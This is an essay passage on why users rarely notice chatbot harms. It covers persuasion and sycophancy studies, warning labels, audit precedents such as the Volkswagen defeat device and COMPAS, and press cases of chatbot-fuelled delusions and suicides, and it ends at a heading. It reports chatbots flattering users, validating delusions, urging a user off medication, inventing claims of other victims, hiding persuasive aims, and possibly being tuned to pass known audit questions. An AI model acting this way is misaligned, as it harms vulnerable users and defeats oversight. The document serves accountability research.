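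The chatbots in that study were most persuasive when they filled their answers with factual claims, and the settings that made them more persuasive tended to make the claims less accurate. In the most persuasive combinations, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. The large number of claims probably makes the influence harder to recognise, since an answer full of facts looks like the help the user came for.

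Much the same team later tested chatbots against 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had paid time to prepare (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*). The AI still moved opinion by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. When the researchers limited it to messages of human length at human typing speed, it no longer had an advantage over debaters who had received further coaching.

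Chatbots can persuade people who know they are being persuaded. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had chatbots argue for a leading candidate in the American, Canadian and Polish elections. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), but the chatbots still changed candidate preferences by more than traditional video advertisements typically do.

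### Labels and warnings

A warning label may not protect people if they can know about persuasion and still be persuaded. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, recruiting 2,800 people and analysing data from 2,610. Participants described a real quarrel of their own to a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified. The set-up came from *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025).

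One group saw no label, and a second saw a banner stating that the chatbot was AI. The third group's banner added that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong, and the fourth group's banner also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being. The two stronger warnings lowered people's trust in the chatbot, its perceived objectivity and their interest in using it again by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. But people who saw these warnings were about as convinced that they had been right in the quarrel, and about as willing to apologise or make amends, as people who saw no label.

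The paper's title slightly overstates its results. Before the experiment, the researchers set 0.15 standard deviations as the smallest effect that would matter. Their 95% confidence intervals for people's belief that they were right extend to 0.19 and 0.20 for the two stronger warnings, so these warnings could have a small benefit but not a large one.

Warnings have worked better when they revealed what the chatbot was trying to do. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. Without any label, it moved opinion by 12.6 points out of 100. A prominent notice that the content was AI-generated made no difference (13.1 points), unsurprisingly, since at least 98% of people in every group knew they were talking with an AI. When a third group saw the same notice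 together with the chatbot's instructions, including the one to conceal its aim, the shift fell to 6.3 points, still about half that of the other groups.

A warning about political bias had a similar effect in the United States. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, selected 2,144 people who held a common economic misconception, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves, and had ChatGPT try to argue them out of it. Some first read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. The strongest version of this message, which included a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party, reduced persuasion by 28%. In the transcripts, participants who had read the warning wrote more and argued back more.

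In that experiment, however, ChatGPT was defending the mainstream view among economists and had instructions to stay truthful, so the warning left more people with a mistaken belief. Suspicion makes people less receptive to good advice as well as bad, so a third party does some harm when it warns the public about a bias that isn't there.

The "Sponsored" labels in the bookshop also revealed a motive, but they seem to have had less effect. Sponsored choices fell by 5.7 percentage points, with a margin of error from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of one, so the labels could have removed up to a third of the chatbot's effect or none of it. Shoppers may be so used to sponsored listings that the label no longer puts them on guard.

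The timing of warnings may matter too. *AI Watchdog* tested a browser tool of the same name, an animated dog that warns users when it detects manipulation. When the warnings appeared during the conversation and required no reply, people followed 53.7% of the manipulative recommendations, compared with 71.7% in the group without the tool. They did not flag more of the manipulation or report greater awareness of it. Each group had only about 30 people, so the experiment needs repeating, but the result suggests that a warning can help people resist influence they still don't recognise.

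All these warnings depended on someone knowing what the chatbot was doing. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr could show participants the chatbot's instructions because they had access to them. They point out that a company's disclosure could be misleading and conclude that such disclosures should be binding and open to audit.

### Users who catch a flattering chatbot

Some users recognise sycophancy without any warning. For *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025 on Reddit's main ChatGPT forum. Many users had grown tired of stock praise, such as answers that began by calling an ordinary question "beautiful" or "perfect".

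Others ran tests. One person who relied on ChatGPT for a start-up deliberately proposed ideas with weak business logic, and ChatGPT supported them anyway. Some pretended to be someone else and asked about their own work. Users also put the same question to Claude or Gemini, compared older and newer versions of ChatGPT, or reworded a question to see whether the answer would reverse.

These are simple versions of what a professional auditor does, and they show that an ordinary user can uncover a bias that no single answer reveals. But a person has to be suspicious already to try them. The study doesn't show how common such people are, because the researchers searched for posts with words related to sycophancy, which selected users who had noticed it. The methods are also better at detecting flattery than a hidden sales pitch. A user can recognise overpraise of an idea she knows is bad, but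 the reader in the bookshop doesn't know what an impartial chatbot would have said about the other four books.

### Chatbots without instructions to persuade

In most of these experiments, the chatbot had instructions to sell, argue or flatter. The results show that people can be influenced without noticing and still enjoy the conversation, but they don't show how often everyday chatbots have this effect. Participants were also paid, and usually had to keep talking for a minimum number of turns. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues doubt that many people would hold long, fact-heavy political discussions with a chatbot in their own time.

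The voice experiment comes closest to ordinary use. Frantzi and colleagues did not tell any of their chatbots to persuade, and they gave one group a chatbot with no assigned position. That chatbot still moved people 0.37 points on the 11-point scale towards the view that feminism had not gone far enough. This suggests that a model's own leanings can shift opinion without anyone intending it. The evidence covers only one topic and one model, which OpenAI has since retired. The control group also spoke only briefly and alone, so part of the shift may have come from discussing the subject for ten minutes, which could have happened with any partner.

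How often this happens outside the laboratory depends on how commercial chatbots behave, including which ones favour a sponsor without a researcher telling them to. Tang and Shin report that OpenAI is introducing advertisements in ChatGPT and has said the advertisements will not alter its replies. A third party would have to examine ChatGPT itself to check that promise, because testing a chatbot they built themselves would not show how ChatGPT behaves.

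## Earlier investigations that found harms invisible to the people affected

Journalists and researchers have often examined commercial products they did not build or control, and several times they found harms that the people affected could not see. Their methods worked on a car, a courtroom risk score and social media feeds, but only some of those methods carry over to chatbots.

### Volkswagen's diesel cars

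The diesel Volkswagen Golf may be the closest parallel to a harmful chatbot with satisfied users. Consumer Reports (2013) asked owners whether they would buy the same car if they could choose again, and the diesel Golf came top among compact cars. Volkswagen had marketed its diesels as clean, and owners could not tell that this was false because they had no means of measuring nitrogen oxides (NOx), exhaust gases that contribute to smog and asthma attacks.

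Routine checks also missed the problem, because Volkswagen's software detected the official test and turned the full emission controls on only while it lasted. *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* (Yacobucci, 2015) explains that these checks included tests that American rules require carmakers to run on their own cars after production. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also tests a few dozen cars a year in its laboratory, choosing some of them because of consumer complaints. The software recognised the test from the steering wheel's position, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure, according to the violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*.

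The people who exposed this were not looking for fraud. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-governmental organisation, wanted to show European legislators that diesel cars could have low NOx emissions, according to a timeline by Thiruvengadam (2019), one of the engineers on the project. It hired a team at West Virginia University to test diesels sold in the United States, where the limits were stricter. The award was about $69,000, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

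The engineers fitted three cars with portable measuring equipment and drove them on Californian highways, city streets and hill roads. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reported that one car emitted 15 to 35 times the NOx limit and another 5 to 20 times. Both cars passed the official test cycle in the California regulator's laboratory. The third car stayed at or below the limit on every route except the hilly one, which suggested that a diesel could comply in most ordinary driving. Thompson and colleagues drew conclusions only about these three cars and did not accuse anyone of cheating.

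Regulators needed their legal powers to find out why the road and laboratory results differed. Volkswagen first blamed a software problem and offered a voluntary recall. It admitted the deception in September 2015, after the EPA and the California Air Resources Board had demanded an explanation, and almost three years after the ICCT first asked for the tests. The case covered about 590,000 cars in the United States, and Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

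The effect on health took longer still to establish. According to Medical Xpress (2019), two economists used car registrations to locate the cheating cars and linked them to data on births in the same counties. Alexander and Schwandt (2022), in *The Impact of Car Pollution on Infant and Child Health*, estimated that one more cheating car per 1,000 cars raised the rate of low birth weight by 1.9% and infant mortality by 1.7%. These are relative increases in fairly rare outcomes, so no parent could have traced a baby's low weight to Volkswagen. The engineers had measured the cars' emissions and the regulators had forced the company to disclose what it knew, but neither had shown how many people the cars hurt.

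### Risk scores in a Florida county

In 2016 the American investigative newsroom ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, a report on COMPAS, software that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, did not publish its calculations. A defendant who learned his own score could not tell how often the software was wrong about other people, or whether it made different mistakes about black and white defendants.

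Reporters could investigate the software because a public body used it in a state with strong open-records laws. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how the reporters requested the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County had scored in 2013 and 2014. They matched the scores to criminal records by name and date of birth, then checked who had been arrested for a new offence within two years. For their main comparison, they counted both medium and high scores as predictions of reoffending.

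| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Of those who did not reoffend, share scored medium or high (false positives) | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Of those who reoffended, share scored low (false negatives) | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Of those scored medium or high, share who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

Both sides calculated correctly but disagreed about which rows to use. ProPublica concluded from the top two rows that the software was biased against black defendants. Northpointe replied that the bottom row was the right test, because a medium or high score meant nearly the same thing for both groups.

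Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved that a score cannot meet both standards when the two groups reoffend at different rates. Let p be the share of a group that reoffends, PPV the share of flagged people who reoffend, and FNR the share of reoffenders whom the score misses. The false-positive rate is then

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If a score has the same positive predictive value (the share of flagged people who reoffend) and the same false-negative rate (the share of reoffenders it misses) for two groups that reoffend at different rates, its false-positive rates must differ. In ProPublica's data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Suppose a score flags 60% of the reoffenders in each group, and 60% of the people it flags in each group go on to reoffend. Out of 1,000 black defendants, 510 reoffend and the score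 flags 306 of them. For those 306 to be 60% of everyone flagged, the score must also flag 204 people who do not reoffend, which is 42% of the remaining 490. The same calculation for 1,000 white defendants gives 156 people flagged out of the 610 who do not reoffend, or 26%.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a more general version. They considered three conditions: a given score corresponds to the same likelihood of reoffending in both groups, reoffenders have the same average score in both groups, and so do non-reoffenders. A score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups reoffend at the same rate. Even meeting them approximately requires something close to perfect prediction or equal rates.

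So ProPublica found a real difference that no defendant could have seen, but the data could not settle whether it was unfair. That depends on whether one cares more about people wrongly flagged or about a score meaning the same for everyone. (Reoffending here also means a new arrest, so the difference between 51% and 39% may partly reflect whom the police arrest.)

ProPublica published its data, which let others check its work. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found that ProPublica had kept too many reoffenders in its two-year files. The mistake inflated the reoffending rates but left the false-positive and false-negative rates essentially unchanged.

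### Buying an advertisement that should not be for sale

Later in 2016, ProPublica reporters tested Facebook by buying an ad in its housing categories. They aimed the ad at people who were house hunting and excluded anyone to whom Facebook had assigned an African-American, Asian-American or Hispanic "ethnic affinity", a label based on the pages and posts that people liked. Facebook approved the ad within 15 minutes, according to ProPublica's *Facebook Lets Advertisers Exclude Users by Race*.

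People cannot complain about an ad they never see. If a landlord had excluded a house hunter by race, that person would have seen an ordinary Facebook feed with one fewer ad. ProPublica's reporters didn't need to find such a person, because the Fair Housing Act of 1968 prohibits housing ads that indicate a racial preference. Their test showed that Facebook would sell ads with racial exclusions, but not how many advertisers had used them or how many people had missed a home as a result. ProPublica also had to clarify that its own ad was placed in the housing categories but was not for housing itself.

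Within weeks, Facebook said it would stop advertisers from using ethnicity as a filter for housing, job and credit ads, the Associated Press reported in *Facebook tweaks race-based ad targeting policy* (2016). A year later, ProPublica bought dozens of rental housing ads that excluded groups including African Americans, Jews, Spanish speakers and people interested in wheelchair ramps, according to the Benton Institute's *Facebook (Still) Letting Housing Advertisers Exclude Users by Race*. The first test had been cheap enough to repeat easily, and the second showed that Facebook had not kept its promise.

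### Looking at other people's feeds

Reporters who buy ads on Facebook see only what it sells to advertisers, so the American newsroom The Markup built a panel of users to see what Facebook showed them. The Markup's *How We Built a Facebook Inspector* (2021) describes Citizen Browser, a desktop application that periodically recorded paid volunteers' Facebook feeds and automatically removed potential identifiers. Panelists also gave their age, race, location and political leanings. Between December 2020 and early March 2021, 2,601 people contributed data, according to The Markup's *How We Built a Facebook Feed Viewer* (2021).

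Panelists knew what was in their own feeds but not what was in anyone else's. The Markup compared the news stories that Trump and Biden voters saw about the January 2021 riot at the US Capitol and found that very few had reached both groups. Before a national election in Germany, posts promoting the far-right AfD appeared in panelists' feeds more than three times as often as posts promoting other parties, according to Waller, who worked on the project.

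These comparisons don't show how much of the difference came from Facebook's algorithm. Trump and Biden voters have different friends and follow different pages, so their feeds would differ even if the algorithm treated everyone alike. The panel produced firmer evidence when The Markup used it to check Facebook's promise to stop recommending political groups. The Markup found that Facebook was still recommending them, especially to Trump voters. Digiday's *The Markup and Mozilla will track Facebook tracking its (opted-in) users* reports that Facebook later changed its code in a way that made the data difficult to collect for a time.

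Automated test accounts make it easier to separate an algorithm's effects from a user's own behavior. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal set up more than 100 of them on TikTok and assigned each one interests, which it revealed only by lingering on certain videos. An account that lingered on sad videos was soon shown mostly videos about sadness and depression. A real user with that feed could easily have assumed that everyone was watching the same things. TikTok objected that real people have more varied interests than a bot, which is a fair point about how often this happens but does not account for the result.

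*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) separates how a user behaves from what the platform knows about them. Language models ran 1,120 accounts on X for 24 days after the 2024 American election. The researchers invented 14 users and gave each one 80 accounts, all of which followed the same description of that person. Some of the 80 differed only in the age, gender or location that X could see. Averaged over all 14 users, these differences barely changed the posts X showed. For particular users, they changed the posts about twice as often as chance would produce, but in varying directions. An auditor who looked only at the average would therefore have wrongly reported that X ignores these traits.

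### Who exposes corporate fraud

All of these investigations succeeded, so they can't show how often third parties look and find nothing, or never look. Research on corporate fraud comes closer to answering this. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They read about 800 news articles per case to identify who first revealed it. For Enron, they credited the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal, not Sherron Watkins, the employee the press called the whistleblower.

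Dyck and colleagues set aside the fraud cases that companies' own boards and managers had revealed, which left 152. Employees exposed 17% of these, the media 13%, industry regulators 13% and auditors about 10%. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the regulator responsible for securities fraud, exposed 7%. (A 2007 draft has somewhat different figures, including 19% for employees and 14% for auditors.) When they weighted the cases by the size of the fines and settlements, the media's share rose to 24%. Journalists have more to gain from a big story, so they may neglect small frauds.

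Employees had an advantage because they came across the evidence at work. They also responded to money. In health care, where people who report fraud against the government can receive 15% to 30% of what it recovers, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person alleged that the company had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their job as a result. Staff at chatbot companies also see evidence that outsiders lack, as the Facebook Papers later showed was true at a social network, but they get no such reward for reporting a harm that defrauds nobody.

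The sample contains only frauds that somebody discovered. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates the rest using the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen after the Enron scandal. Andersen's former clients had to hire new auditors, and investors and journalists had new reason to examine these companies closely. The method assumes that, before the collapse, the companies had committed fraud about as often as others. For example, if this closer scrutiny reveals fraud at three in every 100 former clients, and ordinary scrutiny reveals it at one in every 100 other companies, ordinary scrutiny catches at most a third of the companies committing fraud.

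An estimated third of corporate frauds are detected, with a 95% confidence interval from 24% to 45%. This is an upper estimate, because even the close scrutiny it relies on probably missed some frauds. Corporate fraud should be easier to expose than most harms in chatbot conversations. The law defines it, companies keep accounts that an auditor can inspect, and investors who lose money have lawyers eager to represent them. Third parties therefore probably find well below a third of unreported chatbot harms, though this is a guess based on the comparison.

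### How far chatbots allow the same methods

All of these investigators obtained the product or its records without needing the company's permission. Anyone can open a chatbot account and test it, just as investigators could test a Volkswagen. But the car's software treated every driver on the road in much the same way, while a chatbot's answer can depend on everything the user has written before. Morosini and colleagues point out that auditing a personalised system would require covering every history a user might have, which is impossible. The harmful conversations are on other people's accounts, and public-records laws do not generally cover a private company's logs. A panel like Citizen Browser could collect some of them, but people may be less willing to share their conversations about a marriage or an illness than their Facebook feeds.

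An investigator can compare a chatbot's answers fairly easily, by asking the same question from two accounts that differ only in the user's stated age, or by asking several companies' models. It is much harder to compare what happened to the users. ProPublica could look up who had been arrested again, and Alexander and Schwandt could use birth records, but no register lists people whose opinions have shifted or who bought the wrong book. A third party can therefore copy the West Virginia engineers' part of the Volkswagen investigation much more easily than the economists' part.

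Investigations also take time, and chatbots change quickly. The engineers tested Volkswagen's cars in spring 2013 and reported in May 2014, but the delay hardly mattered because Volkswagen sold cars with the software for seven model years. OpenAI began withdrawing its sycophantic update to GPT-4o three days after finishing the rollout, so an equally slow study would have described a version that nobody was using any more. One remedy, suggested by the second round of Facebook ads, is to use tests cheap enough to repeat often. A third party that put the same questions to a chatbot every week could notice when the answers changed.

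But a fixed list of questions would have the same weakness as the official emissions test. Volkswagen could program its cars to recognise the test because the procedure was always the same and the company knew it in advance. A chatbot company that knew the questions could make sure its model answered those well, and might do so without intending to cheat, just by using them to check its own work. Auditors could keep some questions secret and vary how they ask them, but this would make one week's results harder to compare with the next.

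It also mattered whether people already agreed on what counted as harm. The Volkswagen engineers could compare their measurements with a legal limit, ProPublica could hold Facebook's ad system against the Fair Housing Act, and The Markup could use Facebook's own promise. There was no agreed standard for COMPAS, and the dispute continued even though both sides had the same data. Third parties can test ChatGPT against OpenAI's statement that advertisements will not alter its replies. To test for political slant or flattery, they would first have to say how much is too much. Some people will call a chatbot fair if it treats both parties' positions equally, and others if it follows the evidence, but it cannot do both when the evidence favours one party.

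## Press investigations of delusions and companion apps

When a chatbot user dies or becomes convinced that he lives in a simulation, nearly everyone accepts that something has gone wrong, but people dispute how much the chatbot contributed. Journalists have documented dozens of such cases since 2023. Few of the users complained at the time, because most of them trusted the chatbot and valued its company.

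### A death in Belgium and the early companion apps

In March 2023 the Belgian newspaper La Libre reported that a health researcher in his thirties had died by suicide after six weeks of conversation with Eliza, a chatbot on the app Chai. *Without these conversations with the chatbot Eliza* (2023) calls him Pierre and his widow Claire. Claire's father brought the case to light by emailing Mieke De Ketelaere, an AI expert he had heard about. She had asked on television for more accountability from technology companies. She met the family, and the newspaper reached them through her.

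Claire had known that Pierre was talking to a chatbot, but he had told her not to worry. She learned what they discussed only after his death, when the family found the conversations on his computer and phone. La Libre's reporters read the conversations and interviewed her for two hours. The chatbot, Eliza, had agreed with almost everything Pierre wrote and had not discouraged him when he talked of sacrificing himself.

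Claire is convinced that Pierre would be alive without Eliza, and the psychiatrist he occasionally saw thought so too. But he had been growing more anxious about the climate for two years. Well before he found the chatbot, Claire had pushed him to go to an emergency department, where the psychiatrist on duty saw no reason to keep or treat him. The saved conversations are good evidence of what Eliza wrote, but they can't show how he would have fared in those six weeks without it.

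Chai and the older Replika are companion apps, which offer simulated friends and partners. Replika's experience had already shown that complaints from attached users can be misleading. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a former OpenAI safety researcher recalled that when Replika began charging for erotic messages, around 2020, distressed users wrote on forums that they needed their companions to manage depression and suicidal feelings. They were objecting to the loss of the product, so a company that went by their complaints alone would have given them more of it.

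Courts exposed other cases. One Replika user took a crossbow to Windsor Castle to kill Queen Elizabeth II, and the court proceedings revealed that his chatbot companion had influenced him. The judge found that he was psychotic but still criminally responsible, according to a table of real cases in *Lost in Delusion* (2026). In 2024 the mother of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old American, sued Character.AI over his suicide. He had exchanged messages with one of its chatbots until his last moments, according to published reports summarised in *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025). A lawsuit like hers gives reporters a named plaintiff and quotations from the chats, though the plaintiff's lawyers choose them.

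### Emails about great discoveries

The reporting of 2025 began with emails to Kashmir Hill, who writes about technology for the New York Times. She had received strange emails for decades, but in March 2025 people began writing to her about a momentous discovery they had made with ChatGPT, which they said had told them to contact her. She assumed they were mentally unstable, but many seemed stable when she interviewed them, she said in The Verge's *How chatbots — and their makers — are enabling AI psychosis* (2025). Sam Altman was receiving similar emails that month, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

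The people who sent these emails were delighted with ChatGPT, even while it was harming them. They wrote for help announcing what they had found, not to complain. Hill heard from them only because ChatGPT's answers had included lists of reporters to contact. Users who preferred to keep equally false beliefs private would not have written.

The New York Times' *They Asked an A.I. Chatbot Questions. The Answers Sent Them Spiraling* (June 2025) focused mainly on Eugene Torres, a New York accountant who came to believe that he was trapped in a simulated world. ChatGPT told him to give up sleeping pills and an anti-anxiety drug, take more ketamine and see less of his friends and family. When Torres later accused it of lying, it claimed to have broken 12 other people in the same way and encouraged him to tell journalists, according to Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Tells Users to Alert the Media*. That claim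 is not evidence of other victims, since ChatGPT had no access to other users' conversations and tended to agree with users' suspicions.

The article also covered Alexander Taylor, a 35-year-old with diagnoses of bipolar disorder and schizophrenia. He had used ChatGPT for years without trouble until he started writing a novel with it. He fell in love with a character called Juliet and came to believe that OpenAI had killed her. He charged at police officers with a knife, and they shot him dead.

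The technology writer John Gruber (2025) thought the article claimed too much. He wrote that Hill had shown that ChatGPT fed Torres's delusions, but had no evidence that it caused them. He doubted that a man with prescriptions for sleeping pills, an anti-anxiety drug and ketamine was entirely well, and Torres had raised the idea of a simulation himself. Torres and his mother said that he had no history of mental illness that might cause a break with reality. Neither is an independent witness, and *Lost in Delusion* records that Torres was emotionally fragile after a breakup.

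### Allan Brooks and his transcript

The Times had stronger evidence for its next long case, published in August. Reporters found Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old corporate recruiter from the Toronto area, through a Reddit comment he posted about a three-week delusion after recovering from it. He gave them a full export of his ChatGPT history. The article, which DT Next also ran as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*, describes a transcript of more than 3,000 pages, with 90,000 words from Brooks and over a million from ChatGPT.

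A video his son had shown him prompted Brooks to ask ChatGPT about pi. By midnight ChatGPT had called his loose ideas about mathematics revolutionary. It later told him that his formula had cracked the encryption that protects global payments, and it urged him to warn security agencies. Brooks asked more than 50 times whether any of this was real, and ChatGPT reassured him each time.

The reporters asked outsiders to check the material. The mathematician Terence Tao was unconvinced by the formulas and by the programs that supposedly proved them. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, identified the point where ChatGPT's tone turned from accurate to flattering. The reporters also gave excerpts to Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash through the API, and both kept the delusion going much as ChatGPT had. Each excerpt had fewer than 20 messages and came from a conversation that had already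 gone wrong, so the test doesn't show whether these models would have started the delusion.

During those three weeks Brooks reached the limit of the free version and began paying $20 a month. His friends worried, and the closest knew that the obsession was unhealthy, but several came to share his excitement. He stopped believing in the work after he described it to Gemini in a new conversation and got the reply that the chance of his claims being true was close to zero. He complained to OpenAI only after that. Following some formulaic replies, a support agent acknowledged a "critical failure in the safeguards".

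### Who reaches a reporter

| Case | User's state when the story came out | Who brought it to light | Main record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pierre, 2023 | Dead | His father-in-law, through an AI expert | Chats on his devices |
| Sewell Setzer, 2024 | Dead | His mother, who sued | Messages with the chatbot |
| Eugene Torres, June 2025 | Had accused ChatGPT of lying | Torres, after ChatGPT suggested telling journalists | Chats and interviews |
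| Allan Brooks, August 2025 | Recovered | Brooks, on Reddit | Full export |
| Adam Raine, August 2025 | Dead | His parents | Chats on his phone |

A user who still believes a delusion has no reason to report the chatbot that encouraged it. The harm comes to light only if someone else notices it, or after the user recovers or breaks down. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after confiding in ChatGPT for months. His family had noticed only that he seemed more serious. His father searched his phone for an explanation, expecting to find it in text messages or social media, but found the conversations when he opened ChatGPT.

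Sophie Rottenberg's family was also unaware. According to Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), the chatbot recommended a crisis line, but her mother believes it also kept her from opening up to other people. If her mother is right, the chatbot both worsened the harm and made it harder to find, because Sophie stopped confiding in the people who might have noticed.

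Relatives also file official complaints. *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* recounts one of seven complaints about chatbots and delusions that the US Federal Trade Commission received, in which a mother wrote that ChatGPT had told her son to stop taking his medication. A user who lives alone, or whose family never sees the chats, is much less likely to appear in any of these records.

By November 2025 the Times had found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. Two Bloomberg reporters spent two months interviewing almost twenty affected users and relatives, according to Online Journalism Awards' *The Chatbot Delusions*. The two counts may overlap.

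Published cases also bring new ones to light. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a man still caught up in his own belief recognised himself in the article about Brooks and contacted him. A woman in CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* learned about Brooks from a television report. Journalism can therefore give satisfied users a reason to doubt their satisfaction, which a feedback button can't. But it works best for people whose beliefs resemble the published ones. Some of the growth in reported cases also comes from the publicity, which makes that growth hard to interpret.

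Press investigations rarely cover milder effects. Hill told The Verge that she also hears from people with ordinary consumer complaints, such as a small overcharge, whom ChatGPT has apparently convinced that the New York Times should investigate. She finds this everyday reliance almost more frightening than the breakdowns. No reporter would count these people as crisis cases, and each email on its own is only a slightly exaggerated complaint.

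### The Human Line Project

Many cases now reach journalists, lawyers and researchers through the Human Line Project, a support group that Etienne Brisson, a business coach from Quebec, started in early 2025. One of his relatives was in hospital after a breakdown at the time, Patriquin writes in *Meet the Quebecer leading the human resistance against AI*. The group began with a handful of people on Reddit, including Brooks, and had about 200 members by January 2026. It connects people with lawyers and mental health professionals, according to The National's *AI users are reporting spirals into paranoia, delusion and psychosis* (2025). The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain* reports that the organisers began vetting participants after trolls disrupted early meetings.

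The group also collected accounts through a form on its website. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 of them, 95 from users and 90 from relatives, partners, friends and others. Raters with clinical experience found clear descriptions of delusions in 102 reports, and in about half of those the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs. The raters often disagreed about whether a short account described a delusion, so these figures are approximate.

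The differences between reports by users and reports by other people are the best available evidence of who does not report harm. Raters found a loss of insight, meaning the person could no longer recognise the problem, in 60% of the reports by other people but only 22% of those by users. Morrin and colleagues suggest that people in an acute delusion may be unable to recognise or report it. They add that relatives may simply be more likely to write in about severe or conspicuous cases.

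The reports also bear on Gruber's objection. About 55% of users who described their own case mentioned an earlier psychiatric diagnosis, though only 8% mentioned a psychotic disorder. Relatives mentioned a diagnosis in 9% of cases, but their form did not ask about diagnoses. Previous illness is therefore common among these people, and the overall figure of 32% is probably too low.

Most of the dated harms began between April and September 2025. That timing fits the theory that a more sycophantic GPT-4o was partly responsible. OpenAI had also expanded ChatGPT's memory of past conversations. But ChatGPT was gaining users at the time, and the form opened in August 2025, when people would have remembered recent events best. Nobody verified the reports, and Morrin and colleagues present them as an early warning that cannot show how common the harm is or what caused it.

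### What a transcript can prove

A complete transcript proves what the chatbot wrote, in what order, and in reply to what. Brooks's export showed that ChatGPT had claimed successes it never had and that he had repeatedly asked for the truth. A transcript can also show whether the user or the chatbot introduced an idea, which matters in a case like Torres's. Others can re-examine it later, as a former OpenAI researcher did with Brooks's, according to Fortune (2025). Researchers have since coded such logs message by message. Excerpts are weaker evidence because whoever selects them can leave out the warnings or the user's prompting.

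Chat transcripts don't show the rest of a user's life. Brooks used cannabis regularly, and used more as the conversations became more stressful. The psychiatrist Nina Vasan read hundreds of pages of his transcript and saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features. She thought the cannabis was significant, but Brooks disagreed because he had smoked for decades without such problems. His therapist, who had met him, did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional. Reporters can't be expected to determine whether someone was ill from a much shorter record when professionals disagreed about Brooks, whose record ran to 3,000 pages.

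A transcript also doesn't show what would have happened without the chatbot. Doctors who suspect that a drug has caused a side effect ask whether the effect started after the first dose and stopped when the patient came off the drug. Brooks's case meets that standard fairly well, because his belief grew out of specific claims by ChatGPT and collapsed soon after another chatbot contradicted them. Pierre's case meets it less well, because his distress began long before he started talking to Eliza.

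Some clinical cases appear to have several causes. *Lost in Delusion* lists a 26-year-old woman who, after about 36 hours without enough sleep and a return to stimulants, came to believe that a chatbot could help her reach her dead brother. Her delusions returned three months later, again after poor sleep, although by then she was using a newer model that she found much harder to manipulate. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, clinicians judged the chatbot to be one of several interacting factors and not the primary cause. By contrast, doctors have described a man in his twenties, with no personal or family history of mental illness, who developed delusions while using ChatGPT heavily for his master's thesis.

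### Psychiatric records

Hospital records can provide cases without anyone having to contact a journalist or support group. Researchers in Denmark searched the notes of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and common misspellings, then read the 181 notes that matched. They found 38 patients whose chatbot use appeared to have harmed them, according to Aarhus University's *New research*. The most common problem was delusions, which affected 11 patients, followed by suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and eating disorders. Another 32 patients seemed to be using chatbots constructively, for instance to understand their symptoms or ease loneliness.

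Thirty-eight patients is about seven in every 10,000, but this is not a rate of harm, because staff did not routinely ask patients about chatbots. The search could find only what someone happened to mention and staff wrote down. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the study, calls the cases the tip of the iceberg. He also says that the study does not document a causal link, and that some of the increase over time probably came from staff becoming more aware of chatbots.

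The clinicians wrote their notes for other purposes, so the review counters the suspicion that reporters created the phenomenon by looking for it. It provides little evidence about people like Brooks, because everyone in the sample was already a psychiatric patient. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) says that understanding still rests largely on press cases and individual case reports, and that nobody has yet established a causal relationship.

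### Whether the cases exaggerate

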